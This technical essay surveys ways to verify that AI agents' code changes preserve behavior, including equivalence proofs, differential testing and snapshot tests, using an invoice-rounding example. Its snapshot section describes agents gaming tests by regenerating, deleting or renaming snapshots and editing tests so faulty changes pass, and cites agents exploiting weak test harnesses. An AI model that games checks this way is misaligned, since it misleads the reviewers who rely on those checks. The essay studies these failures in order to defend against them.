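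Two earlier tools failed to produce a valid input that shows this difference. VERT unrolled each loop up to 14 times, and RustAssure worked with arrays of 100 elements. Few programs receive a text of four billion characters, so a team might reasonably accept such bounds if it writes them into the scope.

### Comparing versions function by function

Proving that two similar versions of a program behave the same can be easier than proving that either is correct. Godlin and Strichman give three reasons in *Regression verification*. Nobody has to specify what the program should do, the problem splits naturally into smaller ones, and in most practical cases a tool can automatically find the facts about loops that the proof requires.

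According to a talk abstract published by Microsoft, the tool pairs each old function with its new counterpart and compares each pair separately. Once it has proved the two tax functions equal on the prices in scope, it can replace both with a placeholder when it compares the functions that call them. It assumes only that the placeholder gives equal taxes for equal prices, so it doesn't have to analyze rounding again.

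For a function that calls itself, the tool assumes that the inner calls agree and shows that the outer call then agrees too. This covers invoices of any length without unrolling the recursion.

The placeholder can also omit a fact that the proof depends on. If the agent's version skips the tax function for free items, the invoices come out the same because the tax on zero is zero. The placeholder does not include that fact, so the proof fails even though the change preserves behavior.

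Most of this work proves partial equivalence, which *Regression Verification for unbalanced recursive functions* (Strichman and Veitsman, 2016) defines as equal outputs on equal inputs for runs that finish. A new version that never finished would satisfy this definition, so a team needs a separate check that the program stops. The definition also doesn't work for concurrent programs, because their results may depend on timing, and Chaki, Gurfinkel and Strichman (2012) point out that such a program is not equivalent even to itself.

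### Translation validation

Compilers rewrite code to make it faster, and a mistake in a rewrite can silently break a correct program. Proving a whole compiler correct takes a huge amount of work, so translation validation instead checks each rewrite by comparing the code before and after. An agent's change can go through the same kind of check because the method doesn't depend on what made the change.

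Alive2 does this for LLVM, a widely used set of compiler components, and works much like the solver example above. Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean*, list its limits: it unrolls loops, handles only fixed number sizes such as 32 bits, and can run out of time on complicated code. In their test on 30 correct rewrites without loops, it validated 20 and timed out on the other 10.

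Alive2 checks for refinement, which is looser than equivalence. The new code must give the same result as the old code, except where the old code does something undefined, in which case the new code may do anything. In languages such as C, for example, adding two signed integers is undefined when their sum is too large to store.

A compiler needs this freedom, but it can cause problems in a port. If an old C program happened to wrap around on large numbers for twenty years, a new version that crashes on them still counts as a correct refinement, even though somebody may depend on the wrapping (Hyrum's law).

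### Proofs written by AI

A proof assistant is a program that checks a formal proof step by step. A proof can cover loops of any length by showing that if the old and new programs correspond at the start of one pass, they also correspond at the start of the next. People used to write such proofs by hand, which took too much work for most software. AI agents can now write many of them, and nobody has to trust the agent's reasoning because the proof assistant rejects any proof with a gap.

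Kleppmann writes in *Prediction* (2025) that he would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it. For a refactoring or a port, the old program can define what "correct" means.

Recent studies have tried this on different kinds of change. Britton, Pak and Potanin (2026), in *Refactoring and Equivalence in Rust*, used a conventional tool without AI to perform one common refactoring, moving a block of code into its own function, and to generate the proofs. Kim and colleagues had AI agents prove that AI-written Rust translations refine the original C programs. Ye, Ghai and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software*, asked agents to write a faster version of a function and prove that it always gives the same result as the original. Liao and colleagues had a language model fill in proofs about compiler rewrites, including some that Alive2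 cannot handle.

| Study | Kind of change | Result | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britton and colleagues | Moving a block into its own function | 19 of 20 proved | Rust functions of up to 44 lines |
| Kim and colleagues | Translating C into Rust | 486 of 519 proved | 13.3 lines on average, 154 at most |
| Ye and colleagues | Speeding up a function | 156 of 189 made faster and proved | Standalone functions in the language Lean |
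| Liao and colleagues | Compiler rewrites | 147 of 148 proved or refuted | Code fragments, 28 with loops |

These rates are high, but the code is small and the researchers chose much of it to suit the tools. Britton and colleagues avoided features that their tools could not process, such as nested loops. Their one failed proof was for a good refactoring. The proof assistant could not confirm that its loop ends, although it plainly does. When they planted a small behavioral change in each of the 19 proved cases, every proof failed. In the study by Ye and colleagues, some of the other 33 functions may be cases where the agent found nothing faster, rather than failed proofs.

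A failed proof is hard to interpret. For 26 of the 519 translations, Kim and colleagues' tool, R2C2, reported an input on which the programs differed, but only three of these differences were real errors. In the other 23, the C program had undefined behavior that the compiler had turned into ordinary instructions. So a person still has to examine each reported difference, though there are far fewer of these than translations.

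R2C2 took 23.3 minutes and cost $2.91 per translation on average. The most expensive translation, which had three nested loops, took more than five hours and cost $44.31. The researchers also tried a 312-line image library, where the proof took 12.6 hours for the function that reads files and 7 hours for the one that writes them. Waiting that long may be fine for a one-time port, but not for eleven pull requests a day.

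Equivalence proofs are still mostly out of reach for whole applications. Ye and colleagues had agents port 40 programs into Lean, because Lean can both run code and check proofs about it. The ports passed 87.68% of the hidden tests that the original programs passed. The agents then sped up 92 functions in 17 of the ports and proved each one equal to the version it replaced. Those proofs compare the new functions only with the ported code, so they don't catch mistakes made in porting. Even after the improvements, the applications ran at about a seventh of the originals' speed on average.

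The 2026 study *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?* starts from the problem that a refactoring that preserves behavior can still break an existing proof. A team that keeps proofs alongside its code should expect to repair or regenerate some of them after later changes.

Without proofs, agents that optimize code can exploit weak tests. Ye and colleagues cite an audit that found correctness failures in 39.5% of the GPU programs that one test harness had accepted. Relying on a language model to judge the result is also risky. They also cite T-LLM, which combines a bounded checker with such a judge and has a reported false-acceptance rate of 33.8%.

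### What a proof still takes on trust

Solvers are large programs and have bugs. *Modeling Dynamic (De)Allocations of Local Memory for Translation Validation* (2024) cites a bug report about Z3, a popular solver, which had returned an unsound model, meaning values that did not satisfy the conditions. A team can catch this error by running both programs on the reported input. A wrong "unsatisfiable" answer is more dangerous because it comes with no input to test. Proof assistants reduce the risk by having a small core program do the final check.

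A correct solver can still give a wrong answer if the program is encoded incorrectly. If the tool in the tax example had treated prices as whole numbers with no upper limit, it would have found no difference and missed the $572,662.24 item. R2C2 relies on a formal model of the compiler's intermediate language and on hand-written descriptions of 103 library functions and built-in operations. Two of the three real errors it found occurred only when memory ran out, where the C program returns an error value and the Rust version stops. Kim and colleagues note that a user could change the model so that memory never runs out, which would remove the basis for rejecting those translations.

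An agent that writes a proof must not be able to change the statement it has to prove, or it could prove something irrelevant instead. Ye and colleagues check each proof in a fresh copy of the project, where the agent cannot alter the old function or add assumptions. A team relying on such a proof must also run the code that the proof covers. A proof about Lean code applies to the compiled program only if Lean's compiler translates the code faithfully.

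Finally, someone has to choose which inputs a proof covers and which behaviors it compares. Kim and colleagues set the input restrictions for each program by hand, such as requiring a number to be positive. If a caller can pass zero, the proof does not cover that call. The proofs by Ye and colleagues cover a function's result but not its speed, and they exclude functions that read files or use the network.

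## Differential testing: running the old and new code on the same inputs

When an equivalence proof isn't feasible, a team can still use differential testing, which runs the old and new versions on the same inputs and compares what they do. McKeeman (1998), in *Differential Testing for Software*, presented the method as a way to use computer time instead of human effort. The machine runs a huge number of tests, and people look only at the few whose results differ.

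### The procedure

For the agent's change to the invoice program, the check would go as follows:

1. Build the old and new versions in separate but identical environments, with the same libraries, settings, clock and starting data. If the two shared a folder, one version could read what the other had written.
2. Obtain inputs within the agreed scope. A generator might pick a random number of lines and a random price for each.
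3. Run both versions on every input and record all the observables, including errors and files written as well as the tax.
4. Compare the two records, using the comparator chosen for each observable.
5. Rerun any input that produced a difference, and also run the old version against itself. If it disagrees with itself, the cause may be the clock or a random number rather than the change.
6. Shrink the failing input to the smallest one that still shows the difference.
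7. Report that input, both results, and a command that reproduces them.

Shrinking, which reduces a failing input to a smaller one that still fails, saves the most human time. Suppose the first failing invoice has 40 lines. The tool deletes one line at a time, reruns both versions, and restores the line if they no longer disagree. It then lowers the prices in the same way. It might end with an invoice that anyone can check by hand, with two lines priced at $0.01 and $0.06. The old code rounds the 7.5% tax on each line down to zero, while the new code calculates tax on the seven-cent total, gets 0.525 cents, and charges one cent.

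McKeeman's tool tested a compiler, so the inputs it simplified were computer programs. It used 23 kinds of change, such as deleting a statement or replacing a number with 1, and typically cut a program of 500 to 600 lines to a few lines. This often took 10,000 or more compilations. The tool then wrapped the short program in a script that listed the compiler version and settings, showed the output, and could rerun the test.

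Small failing inputs can look silly, and developers told McKeeman "Nobody would do that" about some of the generated tests. A report on the invoice program should therefore include the original 40-line invoice too. It should also group failures with the same cause, since a random generator keeps finding the same bug until somebody fixes it.

### Which invoices expose the one-cent difference

Rounding a line's tax to the nearest cent changes it by up to half a cent. The old code rounds every line, so these errors add up, while the new code rounds only once. The two results differ when the line errors sum to more than half a cent in either direction, or to exactly half a cent if they lowered the tax.

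| Invoice | Old tax | New tax |
|---|---|---|
| One line of $1.12 | $0.08 | $0.08 |
| Two lines of $1.12 | $0.16 | $0.17 |
| Two lines of $1.15 | $0.18 | $0.17 |
| One line of $1.12 and one of $1.15 | $0.17 | $0.17 |
| Two lines of $2.00 | $0.30 | $0.30 |

In the fourth invoice, one line rounds down and the other rounds up, so the errors nearly cancel. In the fifth, the tax on each line is exactly 15 cents, so there is nothing to round.

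If every price from one cent to $100.00 is equally likely, the versions disagree on exactly 25% of two-line invoices and about 33% of three-line ones. The chance that they agree on 20 random two-line invoices is about 0.3%, so a generator that varies the number of lines will find this fault quickly. It is harder to decide how many agreeing inputs are enough when the fault is unknown, and a later section covers that question.

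One-line invoices cannot reveal that the new code rounds at a different point, though they could reveal other differences, such as rounding exact half cents down instead of up. A company that prices everything in whole dollars also would not see the one-cent difference until it changed its prices, however many invoices it tested.

### From compilers to refactoring tools

McKeeman developed the method at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation by giving randomly generated programs to several C compilers. The generator had seven levels of quality. At the lowest level, it produced random characters. Compilers usually reject such input immediately, but one test crashed a compiler because a line was too long. At the highest level, it produced programs that compiled, obeyed the rules of C as they ran, and printed enough output to reveal differences between the compilers.

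The tests found new bugs every day, most of them in the comparison compilers. McKeeman also suggested using the method when replacing an old compiler with a new one. To avoid upsetting existing users, the check would then flag every result that differed from the old compiler's, correct or not. An agent's refactoring should preserve behavior in the same sense.

In *Differential testing*, Evans and Savoia (2007) applied the technique to successive versions of the same program. They generated one set of tests from the original version and another from the modified version, then ran both sets on both versions. In three programs, this found 21%, 34% and 21% more behavior changes than regression testing alone.

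SafeRefactor, from 2010, applied differential testing to refactoring in Java. The tool, described in *Making Program Refactoring Safer* by Soares, Gheyi and Serey, finds the methods (named pieces of code) that exist both before and after a refactoring, generates tests for them, and runs the same tests on both versions. A test that passes on one version and fails on the other shows that the refactoring changed the program's behavior.

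In their example, a routine edit changes a program's result. A class A, which is a bundle of related code, has a method k that accepts long integers and returns 10. A second class B, which builds on A, has its own k that accepts ordinary integers and returns 20. Another method calls A's k with the number 2 and gets 10. A developer then uses Eclipse, a popular programming tool, to move B's version of k into A, and Eclipse gives no warning. Java now finds two versions of k in A and picks the one for ordinary integers because it matches 2 more closely, so the same call returns 20.

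Soares and colleagues used SafeRefactor to check refactorings that developers had considered safe in seven real programs of 3,000 to 100,000 lines each. They found a change in behavior in one program and compilation errors in two. They then tested refactoring tools by generating small Java programs and applying 22 automated refactorings from Eclipse and a research tool. After more than 80,000 transformations, they had found 67 bugs in the tools, 38 of which changed program behavior. The tools used hand-written rules, so the problem of unsafe refactoring is older than AI agents.

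### Where the inputs come from

Each source of inputs reaches different behavior:

| Source | What it reaches | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Existing tests | Cases that developers thought of | Cases nobody thought of |
| Random generation | Unplanned combinations | Code that runs only under rare conditions |
| Coverage-guided fuzzing | Most branches of the program | Faults that need particular values in code it has already reached |
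| Tests a language model writes for the changed lines | The edited code and its likely uses | Effects the model does not anticipate |
| Production traffic | What users actually do | Rare cases and future uses |

**Existing tests** take the least work to use. A team can catch more differences by recording everything both versions do during each test, not just the values the test checks. But Soares and colleagues point out that when a tool renames a method, it also edits the tests that call it, so the old and new versions no longer run the same tests. An agent can edit tests much more freely than a renaming tool, so the check should use the tests from before the change wherever they still run.

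**Random generation** needs a generator that follows the rules for valid inputs. For a function that searches a sorted list, unsorted lists waste time and may produce differences that don't matter. Writing a good generator used to take an expert. *DIFUZZI* (Dristi and Dwyer, 2026) has a language model write the generator and checks it on 100 random samples before using it.

**Coverage-guided fuzzing** explores the inputs that such a generator can produce. A fuzzer makes small changes to inputs, records which parts of the code each one runs, and keeps those that reach code that no earlier input reached. DIFUZZI tracks both versions at once and stops after 1,000 distinct inputs or 60 seconds. In a test on 500 pairs of short Python and Java programs, it detected every non-equivalent pair that differed by a single planted edit, and 92% of those whose programs were written separately. Three language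 models that judged the separately written pairs without running them detected 51% to 82% of the non-equivalent ones. Those models are no longer among the best, so the gap may now be smaller.

DIFUZZI can miss some changes in behavior. It treats two failures as agreement, even if the error messages differ, and it accepts a generator only if the old program handles the sample inputs normally. Only eight of about 459,000 generated inputs made the original program fail, so the tool hardly tests error handling. It also ignores files the programs write and changes they make to shared data.

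High coverage would not have guaranteed finding the fault in the invoice example. The code can run the same instructions for an invoice with two lines of $1.12 as for one with two lines of $2.00, but only the first invoice exposes the fault.

**Tests for the changed lines** are more direct. *ADAPT* (Haratian, Akar and Tüzün, 2026) gives an agent the change and a tool that runs each proposed test on both versions. If a test passes on both, the tool reports that it is too general, and the agent tries again. The evaluation used 426 pull requests from SWE-bench Verified, each known to change behavior. The agent found a test that failed on the old version and passed on the new one for 62.0% of them with GPT-4o and 89.9% with the newer GPT-5-mini.

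ADAPT assumes that the new version is correct. For a refactoring, a team could ask the agent for any input on which the two versions behave differently. Wrong guesses do little harm because running the code exposes them. But failing to find such an input is weak evidence that the versions are equivalent. Even with GPT-5-mini, ADAPT found nothing for 43 changes that did alter behavior.

*Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution* (2026) found that model-written tests respond more to how much text changed than to what the change does, so they often miss small edits with large effects. Moving the rounding step in the invoice program is one such edit.

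Tests that focus on the new behavior can also miss damage to the old. Fu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Regression Detection for Pull Requests via Structured Oracles*, describe a fix to a video downloader that was supposed to skip broken links but also rejected working ones. A test with a broken link would have passed, but one with a working link exposed the fault. Their tool, ORION, therefore lists the behavior to preserve before writing tests. It found eight bugs that maintainers confirmed in 1,459 recently merged pull requests, taking about 15 minutes per pull request.

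**Production traffic** consists of requests and data from real use. Gulzar, Zhu and Han surveyed 117 engineers at Google for *Perception and Practices of Differential Testing* (2019). Two-thirds said their test inputs contained between 1,000 and a million records. Among those who took samples, 72% used simple methods, such as selecting records at random or taking the first 1% of the data. Some of the others used tools that pick records until the sample covers every field's full range of values.

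Such a tool could still fail on the invoice program. It might cover the whole range of prices with one-line invoices and never combine two lines. Gulzar and colleagues note that Google's sampling methods ignored relationships between fields.

The engineers valued these comparisons mainly as a last check on a whole system, and kept their ordinary tests. One said the comparisons had caught hundreds of bugs that other tests missed. The most common complaint, from 66 of the engineers, was that the comparisons took too long, and many also complained of noisy results. About a fifth saved time by storing the old version's output instead of running the old version again.

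### Running both versions on live traffic

A team can record production requests and replay them later against a copy of the data, or it can send live requests to both versions. For live traffic, a program in front of the service forwards each request to the old version, whose answer goes to the user. It also sends a copy to the new version, whose answer is used only for comparison, so users don't notice if the new version crashes.

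The copied request must not have real effects. Without precautions, one purchase could charge the customer's card twice and send two receipts. Containing the new version takes several measures:

- It gets its own copy of the database, taken from the same moment as the data the old version sees. Otherwise the two could disagree because they read different records.
- Stand-ins replace payment companies, email and other outside services. When the new version tries to charge a card, the stand-in records the attempt and returns the reply that the old version got from the real service.
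- The environment blocks all other outgoing connections and holds no real passwords or keys, so a gap in the stand-ins cannot lead to a real payment.
- It runs on separate machines with limits on time and memory, so that it can't slow the service for users.

The blocked actions can also show that behavior has changed. If the old version charges $12.00 and the new one tries to charge $12.01, the check has found a difference even if both show the user the same confirmation page. If the new version contacts a service that the old one never used, the stand-in has no recorded reply, and the check should report that too.

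Stored data complicates the comparison. If the new version writes a different total to its database, its later responses may differ from the old version's only because they use that total. The team can reset the new version's database to match the old version's after each difference, or look only at the first difference in each sequence of requests.

Live requests also contain personal information, which is a particular concern when nobody has read the new code. If the new code wrote card numbers to its log, the test would log real card numbers, so the logs need the same protection as the customer data, and the team should delete them after the comparison. When Gulzar and colleagues did their study, Google did not allow production data in tests of code that developers had not yet committed to the shared codebase. Under such a rule, checks that run before a commit need invented inputs.

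### How often AI refactorings fail these checks

Dristi and Dwyer (2026) used this method in *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings* to measure how often language models accidentally change a program's behavior. They took 364 Python programs from three sets of programming exercises, HumanEval, MBPP and APPS. They asked six models to simplify each program and, in a separate request, to make it faster. They told the models to return the program unchanged if they couldn't improve it safely.

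This produced 4,368 refactorings. The researchers discarded those that did not compile or ran out of time, which left 3,538. They ran each remaining refactoring and its original on 1,000 or 2,000 generated inputs and counted a single mismatch as a failure. They then checked whether the tests supplied with the exercises would have caught the failures.

| Exercises | Tests per program, on average | Refactorings compared | Changed behavior | Changed behavior but passed the supplied tests |
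|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 7.7 | 1,507 | 333 (22.1%) | 69 |
| MBPP | 3.0 | 766 | 194 (25.3%) | 42 |
| APPS | 21.2 | 1,265 | 406 (32.1%) | 91 |
| All | | 3,538 | 933 (26.4%) | 202 |

The supplied tests missed 202 of the 933 faulty refactorings, or 21.7%. The share missed was about the same for all three sets, even though APPS has seven times as many tests per program as MBPP. Dristi and Dwyer suggest that the extra tests may repeat similar cases. If all the equivalent refactorings passed the supplied tests, about 7% of all the refactorings that passed were faulty.

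The share that changed behavior was 35.1% for Codestral, 34.2% for StarChat2, 26.2% for CodeLlama, 22.0% for Qwen-2.5, 21.7% for Olmo-3 and 18.6% for GPT-4o. It was about 26% for both simplification and optimization. All six models are old by now, with five dating from 2023 or 2024 and Olmo-3 from late 2025. They also answered in one attempt and didn't run the code, whereas a coding agent normally would.

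Cordeiro, Noei and Zou (2026), in *RefactorAssist*, used real projects instead of exercises. They paired 10,000 pieces of code from ten Java projects with existing tests and asked four models to refactor the code. Overall, about one refactoring in four failed. The median pass rate across projects was 66.1% for StarCoder2, 73.1% for Qwen2.5-Coder, 77.2% for Claude Sonnet and 80.8% for GPT-4o.

This study counted a refactoring as failed if it did not compile or if an existing test failed, and did not compare old and new behavior directly. The figures therefore include compile errors and leave out behavior changes that no test covered. In a sample of 300 failures, the most common cause was that the model misunderstood or invented something about the surrounding code (24.3%), followed by inconsistent renaming (15.3%) and added functionality (13.7%). Unhandled edge cases made up 9%.

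RefactorAssist also repairs code. It first fixes simple errors, such as missing imports. If a test still fails, it gives a model the test's output and an explanation of the failure, for up to ten more attempts. The pass rate for StarCoder2's refactorings rose from 68.4% to 80.3% after the simple fixes, and to 94.2% with the best version of the repair process. However, the same tests were used to guide the repairs and to check them, so some repaired code may pass the tests and still behave differently on other inputs. A team that lets an agent retry should keep some inputs hidden from it for the final comparison.

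Newer models still change program behavior on harder tasks. *FrontierRefactor* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested six coding agents, all using models released in 2026, on 60 tasks ranging from 18 to 48,000 lines of code. The agents had to make each program faster without changing what it did, either by editing it in place or by rewriting it in another language. The researchers ran each result and the original on inputs the agents had not seen, with outgoing network connections turned off, and failed any result with even one mismatch.

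Of 1,080 attempts, 774 (71.7%) preserved behavior on every input. Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest rate, 57.2%, while Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash were all between 78% and 80%. The overall failure rate of 28.3% is close to the 26.4% that Dristi and Dwyer found with older models, but these tasks were much harder, so the similar rates aren't evidence that models have stopped improving.

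The kind of change mattered more than the model. Edits in place preserved behavior in 86.5% of attempts, which implies about 57% for rewrites in another language. The rate fell to 32.6% for rewrites of whole packages, which had a median length of about 1,400 lines. Many failures were narrow. For example, one attempt to speed up a network-address package passed 1,564 of 1,567 checks and broke only some obscure rules.

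A comparison of outputs would miss slowdowns. Of the 774 attempts that passed, 208 ran slower than the original, although the task was to make the code faster, and one image-reading program took about thirty times as long.

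## Snapshot tests and metamorphic tests

Differential testing requires a working copy of the old program every time the team runs the check. This can be a problem if the old version takes hours to run or depends on a server the company is about to switch off. A snapshot test runs the old program once, saves its output, and compares the output of later versions with the saved copy. A metamorphic test needs no output from the old program. It runs the new program on related inputs, such as the same invoice with its lines in a different order, and checks that the outputs relate to each other as expected. A team can use it for bug fixes, where the old program gives wrong answers, and for new features, where it gives none.

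### From characterization tests to snapshots

Snapshot tests automate a technique for changing old code that nobody fully understands. Feathers (2002), in *Working Effectively With Legacy Code*, proposed surrounding such code with "test coverings" before editing it. These tests treat the code's behavior before the edit as correct. If that behavior is wrong, the team handles it as a separate issue.

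Feathers later used the name characterization tests. The recipe, which ploeh blog's *empirical characterization testing* (2025) quotes, starts with a test that is bound to fail. For the invoice program, a developer might write a test that expects no tax on three lines of $1.10. The test fails and reports that the actual tax was $0.24. The developer copies that number into the test, which now passes. Feathers, in *Characterization Testing*, admits that this feels like cheating, because the developer never has to work out what the answer should be. But the test will fail if a later edit changes the tax, which is all it needs to do during a refactoring.

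A snapshot test does the copying automatically. Kent Beck, in *Snapshot Testing*, reduces the method to running the code, recording the output, and creating a test that checks for that output. In Jest, a popular testing tool for JavaScript, it works as follows:

1. On the first run, Jest converts the program's result to text and saves it as a snapshot. It has nothing to compare the result with yet, so the test passes whatever the result is.
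2. The team stores the snapshot with the code, either in a separate file or inside the test itself.
3. On later runs, Jest compares the new result with the snapshot. If they differ, the test fails and shows the lines that changed.
4. If the developer wants the new result, a command replaces the snapshot with it. The Jest documentation also describes a mode that goes through the failures one at a time, so that the developer can update or skip each.

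Other tools call the saved output a golden file or golden master.

Snapshots capture the old program's behavior only on the inputs the team recorded. Adding an input later requires running the old version again, so the team should record many inputs while that version still works. Feathers suggests choosing inputs by starting with boundary values, then deliberately altering the code to see which outputs change.

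### What a snapshot freezes

A snapshot preserves old bugs along with correct behavior. A freeCodeCamp tutorial describes a function that charges a 2% fee, except on a transaction of zero, where it charges 100. This looks like a mistake, but the tutorial advises recording the 100 in a test whose name includes the word "currently". If the business confirms the bug, the team can correct the code and the test in a separate change. But users may depend on the odd behavior, as Feathers found after fixing a bug early on.

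The expected values have to come from running the old code. The tutorial warns that an AI model asked to write tests for a discount given to customers over 65 may assume that 65-year-olds qualify. Code that preserved the rule would fail a test based on that guess.

Snapshot tests also check irrelevant details. *On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing* (Fujita, Tomizawa and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that drags a slider on a web page and then saves about 250 lines describing part of the page, including a border color. Another version saves only the slider's position. If somebody changes the border color, only the first test fails.

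*Multi-SWT-Bench* (2026) describes a case in Catch2, a testing tool for C++. An agent wrote four tests for a bug that correctly failed before the fix and passed after it. But Catch2 also has a snapshot of the summary it prints when it runs its own tests. The agent's tests raised the number of test cases in that summary from 409 to 411, so the snapshot test failed even though the fix was right.

A snapshot can also record too little. In another example from freeCodeCamp, a function cancels an order and returns the goods to stock. A snapshot of the order alone would still match if a refactoring removed the step that returns the goods.

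### How well snapshot tests work in practice

Fujita and colleagues studied popular JavaScript projects that use Jest snapshots. They measured how much of the code the tests run, and what share of small, deliberately inserted faults the tests detect. These are the medians:

| | Snapshot tests alone | Other tests alone | All tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements run (249 projects) | 59.6% | 69.9% | 86.7% |
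| Inserted faults detected (51 projects) | 22.2% | 28.8% | 36.5% |

Snapshot tests and other tests mostly detected different faults. At the median, 9.5% of the faults were detected only by snapshot tests, 9.9% only by other tests, and 12.4% by both. Snapshot tests are therefore worth adding to an existing set of tests, but they don't replace it. Even together, the tests missed most of the inserted faults, partly because many of these were in code that no test ran. The tests detected 68.4% of the faults in the code they did run.

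When the inserted fault changed the arithmetic, for example by replacing a plus sign with a minus, snapshot tests detected a median of 1.5% of faults and other tests detected 31.6%. That gap would be a concern for a program that calculates tax, but the median project had only five such faults, and the difference is not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Snapshots are also most common for web pages, so the 1.5% figure may not apply to a team that records tax amounts directly.

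The researchers also surveyed 60 developers who had used snapshots. About half praised them for being easy to create. The most common complaint, from 28.3%, was that the results are hard to review, and 21.7% complained of false alarms. Ten of the 60 said it is easy to overlook a real problem and update the snapshot by accident. Only about 5% of the developers invited gave usable answers, so these percentages are rough.

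Cruz (2024), in *Understanding Snapshot Testing in Practice*, found the same worry in a review of 50 articles and other documents, mostly by working developers. Cruz then looked at 21,910 automated test runs from 260 projects. Of these, 6,402 failed, and snapshot tests caused 1,129 of the failures. That is about 18% of the failures and 5% of all runs. (The thesis gives 5% as the share of failures, which seems to be a slip.)

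Cruz had expected more, given how many developers call snapshots fragile, and suggests that people may resolve snapshot failures on their own computers before submitting. If so, the logs can't show whether they corrected the code or just updated the snapshot.

### Who may update a snapshot

Careless updates are a bigger problem with agents, because an agent told to make the tests pass can do so by updating the snapshots. Suppose the invoice project has a snapshot of $0.24 for three lines of $1.10. The agent moves the rounding step, and the test fails because the new code charges $0.25. The agent runs the update command, Jest writes $0.25 into the snapshot, and the test passes. A later change that restored the correct $0.24 would then fail the test.

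An agent can get the same result without the update command. Jest saves a new snapshot whenever it can't find the old one, so deleting the snapshot file makes the test pass. Renaming the test also works, because Jest looks up snapshots by test name.

Some tools and instructions make it easy for agents to update snapshots. tfplan2md's *Update Test Snapshots*, an instruction file for agents, tells them to "always allow" the script that regenerates every snapshot, because the script doesn't touch production code. It also tells them to verify the new output first and to review the differences before committing. Argos' *Visual Testing for AI Coding Agents* advertises a command that lets an agent approve screenshot changes itself.

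It isn't clear how often agents misuse snapshot updates. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Merged, Not Measured*, studied 1,262 changes in which agents tried to make software faster. Agents changed tests in 37% of them, and in some cases regenerated golden files to match the new output, though one project accounts for much of this. Some of those updates may have been legitimate. But when the researchers reran 30 accepted changes that included test edits, 14 behaved differently from the old code on inputs the tests didn't cover.

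On the other hand, *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese et al., 2026) found that agents modify and delete existing tests less often than people do. By a simple count of the study's 114,134 pull requests, about 22% of those written with agents and 28% of the others modified an existing test. But the study counted only edits to Java code, so it would have missed a regenerated snapshot in a text file.

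Taking the snapshot from the agent's finished code is no safer, because the snapshot then contains whatever the agent got wrong. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis measured a similar effect with ordinary tests in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026). They inserted small faults into 145 pull requests from three Python projects and had a language model write tests for the faulty code. Between 8% and 17% of the tests required the faulty behavior, so they would fail once somebody corrected it. Only 2.4% to 4.8% exposed the fault. Many test generators would have discarded even those, because they keep only tests that pass on the code they are given.

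The snapshots therefore need an owner other than the author of the change. In practice, this means a few rules:

- The owner records the snapshots from the old version before the agent starts, and keeps a copy where the agent cannot write.
- The check restores that copy, overwriting anything the agent submitted in its place, and runs the new code against it.
- The check never updates a snapshot, and it fails if one is missing. Cruz recommends Jest's `--ci` setting, which stops it from saving new snapshots automatically.
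- The agent can propose a new snapshot, but the owner decides whether to accept it. If the change is a refactoring, no snapshot should differ, so any proposed update is a reason to stop.

Restoring a project's original tests can reveal when an agent has changed the code's behavior. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026), the coding agent Codex CLI worked on projects whose written instructions contradicted the existing code. In 20 of 80 runs, it rewrote working code to match the instructions. When the researchers restored the projects' original tests, the tests failed in 17 of those 20 runs.

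A team can still let an agent write additional tests. The tool by Haratian and colleagues gives the agent separate files for these tests and blocks it from writing to the project's existing test files.

The owner only has to read the differences in recorded behavior, not all the code. The owner could even be another agent, preferably one that uses a different model.

### Metamorphic relations

Snapshots are no help if the old program never produced a correct answer. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) introduced a method for such cases in *Metamorphic Testing*. Let f be the program, x an input, and t a transformation that turns x into another valid input. A metamorphic relation R is a required link between the two results:

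R(f(x), f(t(x))) must hold for every x in the stated domain.

For a program that calculates sines, t might replace an angle x with 180° − x, and R might require equal results. The tester doesn't need to know the sine of 37° to test the program. If the answers for 37° and 143° differ by more than a rounding error, at least one is wrong.

Barr and colleagues count this as a partial oracle, because two matching sines could both be wrong. *A mapping study on testing non-testable systems* (Patel and Hierons, 2018) reviewed 137 studies on testing programs without a usable oracle and found more research on metamorphic testing than on any of the four alternatives.

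### Finding compiler bugs by deleting unused code

Compiler testing is one of the method's greatest successes. Le, Afshari and Su (2014), in *Compiler Validation via Equivalence Modulo Inputs*, start from the idea that two programs can be interchangeable on certain inputs even if they differ on others. Their tool works in three steps:

1. Run a C program on an input and note which statements run.
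2. Delete some of the statements that did not run, chosen at random. The shorter program must still give the same output for that input.
3. Compile both programs with the same compiler, run them on the input, and compare the outputs. If they differ, the compiler has probably made a mistake.

Suppose a program has a branch for negative prices and the test input contains none. Deleting the branch cannot change the correct output. But the compiler must translate the program for all possible inputs, so the branch can affect how it optimizes the surrounding code. Deleting it may therefore expose a compiler fault that the original program did not.

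In terms of the definition, x is the C program, t deletes the unused statements, f compiles a program and runs it on the chosen input, and R requires equal outputs.

In eleven months, this method found 147 confirmed bugs in GCC and LLVM, two of the most widely used compiler toolchains. Most were miscompilations, in which the compiler silently produces a wrong program. Developers had fixed more than 100 of the bugs by the time the paper appeared. This is impressive because other researchers had already spent years testing both compilers with random programs. Unlike McKeeman's approach, the method also doesn't need a second compiler for comparison.

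Metamorphic testing suits compilers unusually well because the relation is exact and one program can produce a huge number of variants. Most business software has weaker relations.

### Three relations for the invoice program

If the transformation reverses the order of an invoice's lines, the tax should stay the same. Both the old and the new code satisfy this relation on every invoice, because reversing the lines only changes the order in which each version adds the same numbers. The relation therefore does not detect the rounding fault.

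A better relation is that billing each line separately should give the same total tax. This takes several transformed inputs instead of one. For an invoice with lines x₁ to xₙ,

f(x₁, …, xₙ) = f(x₁) + … + f(xₙ).

For an invoice with three lines of $1.10, the old code charges $0.24 on the whole invoice and $0.08 on each line separately, which also adds up to $0.24. The new code fails the test because it charges $0.25 on the whole invoice but a total of $0.24 on the separate lines. The test finds this fault without any output from the old code.

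Somebody still has to know which rounding rule applies, because this relation would fail correct code if the law required rounding on the total.

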